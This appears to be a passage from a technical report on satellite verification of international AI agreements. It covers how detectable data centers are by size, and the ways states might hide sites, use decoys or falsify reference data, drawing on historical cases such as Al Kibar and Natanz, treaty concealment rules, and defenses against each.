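Koopmanschap and Barten published their analysis in July 2026. They examined how the visible signs change as a site shrinks from 100,000 to 100 H100-equivalents:

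| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Without concealment | With active concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but a hidden site can't be ruled out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly detectable | A hidden site can't be ruled out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
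| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12 m container | Not distinguishable from outside | Not distinguishable from outside |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has a lot of cooling for a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government survey in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. They estimate that a site with this much computing capacity needs only about 2,000 square meters, so a group of cooling towers beside it would be unusual.

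A feature found on 3% of small buildings is unusual, but not rare enough for a search. Among 100,000 such buildings, it would produce 3,000 false alarms, three times as many as in the earlier example. Most of those buildings probably have small units on the roof, not tall arrays on the ground, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how many would remain after excluding them.

Smaller sites resemble even more ordinary buildings, since packaged air-conditioning units like those on a 100-chip container appear on 43% of US commercial buildings. Even a search that identified data centers perfectly would return a long list. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, which average 75 MW each.

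Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis by Clymer. They think it is enough to show that sites of that size can be detected, but not to establish the smallest detectable size. An intelligence agency, or a researcher with more time, might find smaller sites. The figure could also be too optimistic, since the classifier may do worse in countries where data centers look different. They consider active concealment, such as hiding the cooling equipment, even less well studied.

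#### Splitting one large site into many small ones

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that the sites that matter may not be the large, visible ones. Developers are getting better at training one AI model across several data centers that are far apart. A government that wanted 100,000 H100s could spread them over 20 sites of 5,000, and would probably do so even if it raised costs by 30%. Each site would need about 6 MW, which falls in a range where Clymer's sample had no data centers.

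Splitting the chips among 20 sites also gives the searcher 20 chances to find one. If each site has an independent 10% chance of detection, the searcher has an 88% chance of finding at least one. But if the government uses the same disguise everywhere, a search that misses one site will tend to miss them all. Finding one site also doesn't reveal where the other 19 are.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* prioritizes tracking chips over searching for buildings because fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so there is much less to watch. Chip tracking doesn't help with chips sold before an agreement began, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to matter most for those chips.

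Chip counts also limit how many undeclared sites there can be. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it had counted to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This limit is still loose, because a million chips would be enough for 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

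### What Epoch AI's coverage figure means

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI compares the capacity of the listed sites with a total it estimates from chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten give an earlier figure of 15%, based on the 2025 edition of the database, which first appeared in November of that year. That figure is a share of chips, not computing capacity, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but coverage has almost certainly grown.

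Epoch AI finds most sites through text sources, gives priority to large sites, and leaves out most that opened before 2024. The 46% figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that satellites will find a given data center.

The other 54% isn't hidden either. Many of those chips are probably in data centers that their owners discuss openly but that Epoch AI hasn't added. When Epoch AI had matched 15% of all chips to a building, it knew the owners of 78%.

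A database can cover a much larger share of computing capacity than of sites. If one site has 100,000 H100-equivalents and ten others have 10,000 each, a database that lists only the largest site covers half of the capacity but just one site in eleven. Epoch AI says that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant share.

### What a blind test would need

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well analysts can find data centers in an unfamiliar region. A referee would need a complete list of the data centers there and would have to hide it from the searchers until they submitted their answers. If the list omitted a data center, finding it would count as a false alarm. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) faced a similar problem in training a model to pick out AI data centers from public records. It treated data centers without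 an AI label as unknown, because a missing label doesn't prove that a site has no AI chips.

The test should cover every industrial building in the region, not a balanced sample. On a set of 50 data centers and 50 warehouses, 99% of the alarms from the program in the earlier example would be correct, but across the full region fewer than 1% would be. The test also has to be large, because showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01% requires about 30,000 ordinary buildings with no false alarms.

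The referee should report results separately by size and include at least 30 sites between 1 and 10 MW, where the existing evidence is weakest. Some of the companies and countries should be new to the program. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* similarly tested its model on companies left out of the training data. The rules must also define what counts as one site. Epoch AI generally groups buildings less than 10 km apart if they share an owner or operator, so finding one hall could count as finding a whole campus.

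Searchers who are allowed to read the news will do better than those who have only images, so the two groups need separate scores. It would also be useful to record the step at which each site was lost, because a sharper image wouldn't have helped if the grid filter had removed the site.

Even a good test of this kind would use sites that their owners built openly. To measure how often hidden sites are detected, some owners would have to disguise theirs for the test. Without disguised sites, the measured detection rate is probably an upper limit on the rate for sites that a government is trying to hide.

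## Concealed buildings, hidden heights and decoys

The owners of most sites described so far made no effort to hide them. An owner who wants to hide a site can try to disguise its footprint, height, visible equipment, heat or purpose. Each attempt tends to leave a trace elsewhere, because excavated soil has to be put somewhere and the site still needs a power supply.

### Footprint

If a tarpaulin or light shed covers a site, the image shows the outline of the cover and the surface model gives its height. Even when accurate, these measurements don't show what is underneath. The analyst then has to rely on traffic to and from the site and any images taken before the cover went up.

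Covers that hide a site also have to be removed for heavy work. In September 2007, Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at Al Kibar in eastern Syria. According to the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), Syrian crews then cleared the ruin largely at night or under tarpaulins. But when they blew up the rest of the building, they exposed the heavy concrete structures around the reactor.

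An owner who moves computers into an existing building adds no footprint, so surface models from before and after the move show no change to the building. For example, xAI's Colossus occupies a former appliance factory, so the visible changes were in the equipment around it.

If the owner splits the computers among many small sites, every footprint is genuine, but images don't show the purchases and network traffic that connect the sites.

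### Height

Suppose a hall has an interior height of 12 m and its floor lies 5 m below the surrounding ground. Ignoring the thickness of the roof, it stands 7 m above ground. The stereo height, the shadow and the lean of the walls will all give 7 m because all three are measured from the ground outside, so their agreement doesn't rule out a sunken floor.

The missing 5 m can double the upper limit on estimated power. With the earlier assumptions of 5 m per floor and 5 kW per square meter, the limit for a hall of 200 by 60 m is 60 MW if it is 7 m tall (one floor) and 120 MW if it is 12 m tall (two floors).

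A stereo pair from the weeks when the pit was open recovers the difference. If the surrounding ground is at 100 m, the early surface model gives 95 m for the bottom of the pit and the later one gives 107 m for the roof:

$$h = z_{\text{roof, later}} - z_{\text{pit, earlier}} = 107 - 95 = 12\ \text{m}.$$

The analyst first has to align the two models on undisturbed ground. Independent errors of 0.6 m for the roof, 0.4 m for the pit and 0.3 m for the alignment give a combined standard deviation of 0.78 m, so 90% of measurements fall within 1.3 m of the true value. The measured height from pit to roof is an upper limit on the interior height, because the floor slab and any fill below it take up part of the pit.

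One image may be enough to measure the pit's depth if the sides are steep. With the sun 40 degrees above the horizon, the rim of a 5 m pit casts a shadow 6 m long on the pit floor, or 20 pixels at a ground sample distance of 30 cm. If the sides slope less steeply than the sun's rays, the rim casts no shadow.

Satellites can photograph the pit only while it is open. If it stays open for ten weeks and a satellite images the site once a week, with a 30% chance of clear sky each time, the chance of at least one clear image is 97%, and of at least two, 85%. These images have to be taken during those weeks, so a regular archive of a region is worth having even before anyone suspects a site in it.

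Without such an image, the excavated soil is the next best clue. The pit in this example has a volume of 60,000 cubic meters, or at least 4,000 loads for a truck that carries 15 cubic meters. A large heap of soil near a low building is a reason to look for a basement. The lack of a heap is only weak evidence against one, since trucks can take the soil away.

Raised ground, like a sunken floor, makes a building look shorter than it is. If the owner piles earth 3 m high against the walls of a 12 m hall and the analyst measures ground height at the top of the pile, the hall appears to be 9 m tall. A terrain model from before construction reveals the error. A false roof makes a building look taller. A light shell 3 m above the real roof makes the same hall appear to be 15 m tall, and it can also change the building's shape. A surface model doesn't show whether a roof is a thin shell or solid,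 but images taken during construction can.

#### Underground halls in Iran

Iran built its main uranium enrichment plant, near Natanz, in secret. An Iranian opposition group drew attention to the site in August 2002, one to two years after construction began. Commercial images from that September showed large halls standing in open pits. Workers later covered the halls with earth, and the underground plant eventually held more than 18,000 centrifuges. A surface model made after the halls were covered shows little more than leveled ground, so the outline of the halls comes from the early images.

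A tunnel never exposes the hall, so the analyst has to work from the terrain and the spoil. Iran began digging into a mountain just south of Natanz after an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at the plant in July 2020. The thickness of rock above a hall is

$$\text{cover} = z_{\text{surface above hall}} - z_{\text{tunnel mouth}} - \Delta z_{\text{tunnel}} - h_{\text{hall}},$$

where $\Delta z_{\text{tunnel}}$ is how far the tunnel climbs between its mouth and the hall. If the surface is 110 m above the tunnel mouth, the tunnel is level and the hall is 10 m tall, the cover is 100 m. A slope of 3% over 300 m would change that by 9 m.

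The hall's location is less certain, because the image shows the entrance but not the end of the tunnel. In 2023, researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in California, put the depth at 80 to 100 meters, relying partly on the size of the spoil heaps. The size of a heap indicates how much rock was removed, so it can only suggest how far the tunnels go. If the rock expands by half when broken, a heap of 150,000 cubic meters came from 100,000 cubic meters of excavation, including the tunnels.

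Neither figure shows what the halls are for. Iran had said the project would replace the workshop, and no measurement from above could test that. In *Is the facility at Qusayr, Syria an underground nuclear facility?*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues had the same problem. Press reports had linked the site to a reactor, an enrichment plant or stored reactor fuel. Some of what they saw in commercial images fitted those reports, but they could not confirm any of the claims, and the site's purpose remained unknown.

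### Equipment and the reactor at Al Kibar

If some cooling equipment is indoors, underground or elsewhere, counting the visible units gives only a minimum estimate. If all of it is hidden, the estimate is zero. Analysts can also look for the equipment's connections, such as trenches, pipes and cables, which are easiest to see during construction.

Al Kibar is the best documented case of this kind. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) used archived images to date the start of construction to between April 26 and August 4, 2001. The building stood in a canyon near the Euphrates, where an earth bank blocked the view from the canyon floor. It resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon until the builders changed its outline by adding thin outer walls and a light roof.

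At the 2008 briefing, a US intelligence official explained that the finished building had none of the outside features he would expect of a reactor, such as a large power supply, ventilation or a cooling system. The site did have them, but in forms that were hard to see:

| Expected sign | What Al Kibar had instead |
|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Pipes from the Euphrates to an underground tank, and another pipe back to the river |
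| Power supply | Buried high-voltage equipment |
| Ventilation stack | Air intakes along one wall; a stack could have gone through the false roof later |
| Guards and air defenses | None nearby |

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) describes the buried power equipment, and Oleson's *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (2019) describes the lack of guards. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2008), citing US government experts, describes the ventilation and corrects its earlier interpretation of the missing stack.

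#### How long it took

By 2005, before satellite images had provided any clue, US intelligence had reports of a joint project between North Korea and Syria somewhere in the province of Dayr az Zawr. The reports narrowed the area enough for analysts to search satellite images, and they found a large building in a remote spot. They then went back through the archive, but the only good images showed the building already complete on the outside. Ogle Earth's *Syria reactor ISIS report points to late discovery* (2008) quotes a report that US intelligence labeled it an "enigma facility".

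In the spring of 2007, the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, inside and outside the building. They showed the reactor vessel under construction. Analysts proved that the photographs came from this building by matching the windows, doors and a ventilation duct in them to the satellite images. The building had been discovered at least four years after construction began, and it was identified as a reactor after almost six.

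Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, claimed that images would soon have settled the matter anyway. The Arms Control Wonk post *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) quotes him as saying that the cooling pipes laid to the river in spring 2007 would have left little doubt. Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the blog, distrusts such flattering accounts from an agency about its own work. The pipes were a strong clue, but Hayden was judging them in hindsight.

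Outside researchers had a similar advantage. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, searched a commercial image from August 10, 2007 and found the tall building and a pump station by the river, about 780 m away. They published the location seven weeks after the air strike. By then they knew that Israel had bombed something in the area, so their success doesn't show they would have found the reactor in an ordinary search.

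#### What was missing, and what was below ground

The concealment also affected the later debate over whether the building was a reactor. Yousry Abushady, a nuclear engineer, argued that it couldn't have been. According to Porter (2017), he pointed to the missing cooling tower and the lack of supporting buildings like the 20 or more at Yongbyon. The IAEA found that the river pumps could cool a reactor producing 25 MW of heat, and noted that some reactors of this type have no cooling tower.

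Abushady also considered the building too low, compared with about 50 m for the one at Yongbyon. A reply on Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that the 50 m might include the stack, in which case he had compared the height of a stack with that of a roof. More importantly, the IAEA's analysis allowed for the considerable part of the Syrian building that was below ground, so even an exact roof height couldn't have settled the dispute without the depth of the excavation.

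The IAEA became more confident only slowly. In 2008, it could not rule out a non-nuclear purpose. In 2011, after analyzing images of the ruin, ground samples and the water system, it judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Inspectors returned after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, and in August 2026 they confirmed that the excavated cooling system was consistent with a reactor, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026). In September, 25 years after construction began, the agency's board closed the investigation (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria's Past Secret Nuclear*, 2026).

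### Heat

Al Kibar is a poor guide to how well a data center could hide its power use and heat. The reactor never ran, so there was no heat to hide. It also wasn't designed to generate electricity, and it needed power mainly for pumps. To be useful, a data center has to draw a large amount of power and get rid of the same amount of heat, day and night.

Even in operation, the reactor would have released about 25 MW of heat. A data center that uses 100 MW releases four times as much, and the heat has to leave by some route:

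| Route | What 100 MW requires | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Air that warms by 10 °C | 8,300 m³ of air per second, or about 1,700 m² of openings at 5 m per second | Vents and fans |
| Evaporating water | About 3,500 m³ of water per day | Water supply, vapor plumes |
| River water that warms by 10 °C | 2.4 m³ of water per second | Intake, outlet, warm water downstream |

Moving the cooling equipment away from the hall makes the roof look cold in a thermal image even when the computers are running. Pipes carry the heat away, and it is released elsewhere. An analyst who checks only the hall will conclude that it is idle, so the search has to include nearby rivers, lakes and industrial buildings.

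None of this guarantees detection. A thermal camera detects only a small part of a data center's heat, and a warm outlet could belong to a factory. But a data center needs large cooling flows, so it can't be hidden in many of the places where a smaller or inactive object could be.

Stored material is hard to find by satellite. In July 2026, the new Syrian government told the IAEA about a site that the agency hadn't known of, and inspectors found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal there. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said they had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it. That much uranium metal takes up less than 4 cubic meters and needs neither power nor cooling, so satellite images could show almost no sign of it. AI chips stored in a warehouse are just as hard to detect, but they can't be used to train a model while they are in storage.

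### Identity and decoys

Concealment can also mean claiming a false purpose for a visible object. Syria said the destroyed building was a missile-related military installation and the pumps on the river served a civilian water treatment plant about 5 km to the east. The IAEA found that the pumps hadn't been connected to the plant before the bombing. Afterwards, Syria removed sections of the pipe that returned water to the river and laid a large new pipe to the plant. An analyst who had only the later images might have accepted Syria's explanation.

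Even with images from several dates, the pipes were open to interpretation, because an image can show where a pipe runs but not which way the water flows. The Institute for Science and International Security compared images from August 2007 and January 2008 and found that the new trenches followed almost exactly the path of an older line. SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015) interprets the water supply in 2007 as running from the treatment plant to the building. Both interpretations are compatible with the IAEA's, since the agency found that the site had a supply of treated water as well as river water.

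Changing a site's appearance can attract attention. In May 2008, the IAEA asked to visit three other locations in Syria, and images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers shortly afterwards. The agency acknowledged that this activity might have been unrelated to the reactor. In 2026, it reported that all three locations were connected with the reactor, one of them through work on nuclear fuel, according to ETV Bharat's *UN Report Finds Syria Was Building A Nuclear Reactor In Deir El-Zour* (2026).

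In the autumn of 2023, researchers using commercial satellite images recognized decoy bombers painted on the concrete at Russia's Engels air base. A painted outline can pass for an aircraft in a coarse image taken from directly overhead. But unlike paint, the tail of a real Tu-95 bomber stands about 12 m above the ground, so it casts a shadow and appears in a good height model.

The same test exposes a painted or inflatable data center but not an empty hall with real cooling units, because the hall's height, footprint and equipment are all genuine. An owner might build one to exaggerate its computing capacity or to waste inspectors' time. Its power line would carry little current, it would receive few deliveries, and its fans would stay cold. Inspectors would have to observe the site repeatedly to detect these signs, and a new data center that hasn't started operating would show them too.

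Decoys are expensive at this scale, but a few can make a search much less reliable. In the earlier example with two independent tests, 18 buildings passed both, and 8 of them were real data centers. If 20 decoys also pass both tests, the share of passing buildings that are real data centers falls from 45% to 21%.

### Treaty rules against concealment

Arms control treaties have restricted concealment since 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on missile defenses and the SALT I Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. Both treaties rely on "national technical means of verification", which include each side's own satellites. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification or use deliberate concealment to impede them. The rule is in Article V of the Interim Agreement,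 according to a summary by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks.

The rule applies only to concealment that is deliberate and that impedes verification of something the treaty covers. Under the treaties, it also doesn't require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. Building missiles under a factory roof is therefore allowed if that was already normal practice, even though the roof hides them.

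This exception was central to the dispute over American missile silos. From 1973, the United States placed prefabricated shelters over Minuteman silos while strengthening the silos. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters hid the work from its satellites. The United States replied that they protected fresh concrete and equipment from the weather, and that it had also used shelters during the original construction.

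Both arguments had some merit. The shelters did serve a practical purpose, but they also kept satellites from seeing whether workers were strengthening a silo or enlarging it for a bigger missile. The two governments discussed the complaint in the Standing Consultative Commission, which they had set up to handle questions of compliance, and in 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, would have banned shelters over silos for intercontinental missiles if they impeded verification.

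The United States also had complaints. In a conversation recorded in a Ford Library document, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger listed "concealment and deception at missile test and production facilities" among four issues to discuss. Critics blamed the wording of the agreements. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that terms had remained undefined because the ambiguity suited Soviet plans for new weapons.

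A similar rule for data centers would raise the same question about what counts as normal practice. Chinese operators already put substations indoors, and many data centers keep their chillers under a roof. A rule that exempts existing practice would exempt these arrangements too. The silo dispute suggests that the rule should name the objects that must stay visible, and the stages of construction when they must, instead of requiring proof of the owner's intentions.

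### Could a very large data center stay hidden?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that the violator is a well-resourced government, and warns that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats confirming that there are no hidden data centers as a separate goal of verification. For this, it relies on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a less robust supplement.

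Koopmanschap and Barten are somewhat more optimistic about the largest sites they examined, although they don't rule out that one could be hidden. Such a site needs about 100 MW of power and matching cooling, which supports their view.

Part of the disagreement arises because people don't separate noticing a building from recognizing what it is. At Al Kibar, US analysts had images of the building for a year or more before they could identify it. They would probably notice a large data center sooner because of its power and cooling, but other industries also use 100 MW around the clock, so that demand alone wouldn't identify it. A government that controls the permits and electricity records can describe the building as something else, and images alone may not disprove the claim.

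Slow identification also helps the owner. Al Kibar took almost six years to identify. If a data center took as long and was built in the usual 18 to 30 months, it could run for more than three years before anyone outside knew.

That delay would probably be shorter now. Ogle Earth points out that a member of the public could have spotted the Syrian building first if Google Earth had had more than coarse images of the region before late 2007. Free Sentinel-2 images now cover most land every few days, which makes it much easier to notice new construction and to look back at the foundations. But their 10 m pixels would still have shown the Syrian building as only a few pale squares, and identifying it took photographs from inside.

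## False reference points and altered images

An owner who can't hide a site may still be able to corrupt the data analysts use to measure it. Accidental errors in reference points and height models tend to differ between sources. If the inspected party supplied the data, the errors may all skew the measurements in its favor.

| What the party falsifies | Effect on the measurement | What can expose it |
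|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of reference points | Moves the site | An independent measurement of the same points |
| Survey markers on the ground | The image shows the new place, but the coordinates describe the old one | Permanent features, such as road crossings, in older images |
| Satellite navigation signals during a survey | The receiver records false positions, possibly with the same shift everywhere | Points outside the reach of the false signals |
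| Published maps | Moves or distorts everything taken from the map | Satellite images with their original sensor models |
| Reference height models | Changes the ground height under a building | Ground heights from the analyst's own stereo pair |
| Sensor-model files | Moves the image or stretches the heights | A second copy from the satellite's operator |
| Images | Adds, removes or changes objects | Images from another operator |

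A false position has little effect on its own, because the hall's length, height and cooling equipment stay the same. Like an accidental position error, it matters mainly near a boundary or when the ground height comes from a separate terrain model. On a 5% slope, a shift of 20 m uphill or downhill changes the ground height by 1 m.

### Official maps with deliberate errors

In September 1988, the Soviet Union's chief cartographer, Viktor Yashchenko, admitted in the newspaper *Izvestia* that his agency had distorted nearly all public maps for about 50 years on the orders of the secret police. Mapmakers had moved roads and rivers and tilted city districts. The army kept accurate maps for its own use.

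The errors in Soviet maps varied from place to place. An analyst who took ten road crossings from one of these maps would find that no single shift fitted them all, which would be a reason to distrust the map.

China's distortion is much smoother. Chinese rules require public digital maps to use a coordinate system called GCJ-02, which displaces points by up to several hundred meters from their WGS84 positions. The government has never published the formula, but programmers have reconstructed it, and free software can largely reverse the offset. In the reconstructed formula, the offset changes by only a few meters per kilometer, so ten points around a single site would have almost the same error and agree well with each other.

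The GCJ-02 offset affects maps, not satellite images, so the streets on an online map of a Chinese city may not line up with the streets in the satellite image. An analyst who enters GCJ-02 coordinates as if they were WGS84 will look for a hall hundreds of meters from where it stands and may wrongly accuse the owner of a false declaration. It is also difficult to survey the reference points independently, because Chinese law restricts private surveys.

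### One false point or ten

The usual correction shifts the image by the average difference between marked and predicted positions at $n$ reference points. A point's residual is the difference that remains after this shift. Suppose the inspected party has displaced $k$ of the $n$ points by the same distance $b$ in the same direction. Leaving aside random errors, the corrected position is wrong by $kb/n$. The size of the residual is $b(1-k/n)$ at each false point and $kb/n$ at each genuine one.

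With ten points and a displacement of 20 m, this gives:

| False points | Position error with the average | Residual at false points | Residual at genuine points | Position error with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m | 18 m | 2 m | 0 m |
| 4 | 8 m | 12 m | 8 m | 0 m |
| 5 | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 6 | 12 m | 8 m | 12 m | 20 m |
| 10 | 20 m | 0 m | none left | 20 m |

A single false point stands out with a residual of 18 m. The analyst removes it, repeats the correction and gets the right position. With five false points, the analyst can tell from the residuals that something is wrong, but not which half of the points is false. With six, the genuine points have the larger residuals, so an analyst who removes the points with the largest residuals will discard genuine ones.

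If all ten points are false, the fit is perfect, so the analyst needs an independent reference or the satellite's own record of its position and pointing. If an image has its stated accuracy of 5 m CE90 ($\sigma \approx 2.3$ m along each axis), the chance that it needs a correction larger than $R$ is $e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2}$. For $R = 20$ m, this chance is practically zero, so a correction of that size reveals the false points even though the residuals don't. A GCJ-02 offset of several hundred meters would be even more obvious. But a 4 m shift would go unnoticed, because nearly one in four images with this accuracy needs a correction at least that large even when the reference points are correct.

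A forger can hide more patterns of false reference points when the correction has more parameters. If the party displaces each point in proportion to its distance from one edge of the image, correcting by a constant shift leaves residuals, but a linear correction fits the whole pattern as a stretch.

### False heights

Falsified heights affect a building only if they change the difference between roof and ground. If the party raises every reference height by the same amount, the offset cancels and a 12 m hall still measures 12 m. If the false heights rise steadily by 1 m per kilometer, the surface model tilts. Across a building 100 m long, the tilt adds only

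$$\frac{1\ \text{m}}{1{,}000\ \text{m}} \times 100\ \text{m} = 0.1\ \text{m}.$$

A local change to the terrain model does much more damage, because it changes the building's calculated height by the full amount. If the terrain under a 12 m hall is raised by 5 m, the hall appears to be only 7 m tall. An analyst can detect this by comparing the terrain model with their own surface model on the open ground around the hall. If the raised patch ends at the walls, the terrain model has a step there. If it fades out gradually, the two models give different heights for the parking lot. Measuring the ground height in the same images as the roof avoids the problem altogether.

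If the party raises or lowers a whole reference model by 1 m between two dates, and the analyst aligns each surface model to the version available at the time, the change looks like 1 m of construction or earthwork across the whole site. The analyst can prevent this by keeping the copy used for the earlier date and aligning both surface models to it.

#### Edited sensor models

The sensor-model file is plain text, and changing a few numbers in it can move an entire image. Adding 0.0001 degrees to the latitude offset shifts the image about 11 m north.

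Changing the height scale $s_h$, which converts normalized heights to meters, is more subtle because it changes the measured heights of buildings. If someone increases $s_h$ by 10% in both files of a stereo pair with the same height offset, the lines of sight still meet, but every measured height difference grows by 10%, so the 12 m hall appears 13.2 m tall. On flat land, nothing else looks unusual, but a 100 m hill would appear 10 m taller and disagree with any global height model.

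The change also makes the lines of sight steeper. In the edited file, a satellite that was 25 degrees from the vertical appears to have been at 23 degrees. The analyst can calculate this angle from the sensor model and compare it with the satellite's published orbit and with the angle in the metadata, though a careful forger would have edited the metadata too. A simpler precaution is to get the file directly from the operator.

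### The smallest error a test can find

Real residuals also contain random errors, so a small false displacement can go unnoticed among them. In the 1960s, the Dutch geodesist Willem Baarda worked out how large a single error must be for a test of the residuals to probably detect it.

His formula depends on the redundancy number $r$, the share of a point's error that appears in its own residual. For a constant shift fitted to $n$ equally accurate points, $r = 1 - 1/n$. With ten points, 90% of one point's error appears in its residual and the other 10% goes into the fitted shift.

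If each point has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, its residual has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt r$. The test flags a residual larger than 3.29 of these standard deviations, which happens to an honest point once in 1,000 cases (0.1% significance). For an 80% chance of detection, the false displacement has to push the expected residual 0.84 standard deviations past that limit, or 4.13 in total. The smallest detectable error is therefore

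$$\nabla = \frac{4.13\,\sigma}{\sqrt r} .$$

An error of this size shifts the corrected position by $\nabla/n$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ m in each coordinate, the results are:

| Reference points | Redundancy number | Smallest detectable error | Resulting shift in position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None, however large | The full error |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.9 m | 1.5 m |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.5 m | 0.8 m |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.3 m | 0.5 m |
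| 10 | 0.90 | 2.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 20 | 0.95 | 2.1 m | 0.1 m |

Adding reference points barely lowers the smallest error the test can detect, but it greatly reduces the harm an undetected error can do. With only two points, the residuals are always equal and opposite, so the test shows that the points disagree but not which one is false.

The inspected party can weaken the test by supplying points that are hard to locate precisely, such as the corner of a hedge. If $\sigma$ rises to 2 m, the smallest detectable error with ten points is 8.7 m. The analyst should therefore choose the features and ask for their coordinates rather than accept a ready-made list.

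Baarda's formula covers a single false point among correctly reported ones, but not coordinated errors. If the party moves all ten points the same distance in the same direction, whether 2 m or 20 m, the residuals don't change.

### Defenses

There seems to be no published test of whether satellite analysts would notice manipulated reference points. The defenses below are based on the geometry and on methods developed to catch honest mistakes, so nobody knows how well they would work against a government that had prepared for them.

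**Withheld check points.** Check points supplied by the same party can expose an isolated false point, but not a shift common to all points. What helps is measuring some of the points again, independently. If the party has moved all ten alike, a single new measurement is enough. If it has moved three of the ten, measuring three at random catches at least one of them with a probability of

$$1 - \frac{7 \times 6 \times 5}{10 \times 9 \times 8} = 71\% .$$

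The party shouldn't know in advance which points the analyst will measure again.

**Robust fitting.** The median in the earlier table stays correct with four false points out of ten. Other robust methods give less weight to points that fit badly, or remove them. The bundle adjustment by Marí and colleagues does both for matches between images. It first fits with a penalty that grows more slowly for large errors than the usual squared penalty, then discards matches whose error exceeds a threshold and repeats the fit on the rest.

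All these methods assume most points are correct. Mismatched road crossings are usually inconsistent with each other, so the correct ones form the largest consistent group. A forger can make the false points consistent, and once they are in the majority, the software keeps them and discards the genuine ones.

References outside the party's control include road crossings on the other side of a border that appear in the same image, heights from NASA's laser satellite, and points from radar images, which are accurate enough to reveal a shift of a meter or two. The analyst still has to check where a reference product got its coordinates, because a foreign map may have copied them from the national one.

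**Several satellites and operators.** With the accuracy assumed above and no falsification, one image in 1,000 needs a correction of more than 8.7 m. This limit falls to 4.3 m for the average of four images and to 2.9 m for nine, provided their errors are independent, which requires images from different passes. The more images are averaged, the less a party can shift the site without being noticed. Using several operators, preferably under different governments, also makes it harder to falsify the images and their sensor models.

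### Forged satellite images in 2025 and 2026

Forged satellite images have become common in wartime. After the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an image circulated that seemed to show a destroyed S-400 air defense system at India's Adampur air base. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that someone had added black spots to the image. NDTV also described a genuine image with a false caption, which presented dark patches at a base in Bhuj as another destroyed S-400. The patches were probably oil stains, and the image was from February, before the fighting.

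More forgeries appeared after the strikes on Iran began in February 2026. DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined several of them, and Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, described others for the news agency AFP:

| Image | What was false | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| "Destroyed" US radar in Qatar, posted by the Tehran Times | AI-generated damage on a Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain | Parked cars in identical positions; buildings that changed shape |
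| Burning oil fields in Qatar | Fire and smoke, probably added to a real image | A visible watermark from Google's Gemini |
| Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar | Smoke plumes over the real layout | Explosions at nearly identical stages |
| Air strike on a painted aircraft in Iran | The AI-generated scene | Nonsensical coordinates; Google's invisible SynthID watermark |

These were careless forgeries. A better one might not have been caught, so the list doesn't show how often forgeries succeed.

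Shadows can also reveal that new damage was added to an old image, because if the forger keeps the old shadows, they won't match the new date. The picture from Bahrain dated from February 10, 2025. The noon sun there is about 49 degrees above the horizon on that date and about 56 degrees on March 1. A 12 m building therefore casts a shadow about 10 m long on February 10 and 8 m long on March 1, a difference of about 7 pixels at 30 cm per pixel.

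Exposing a forgery doesn't disprove the claim it was meant to support. Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and DW reports that images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed real damage. The analyst should discard the forged image and test the claim with a different image.

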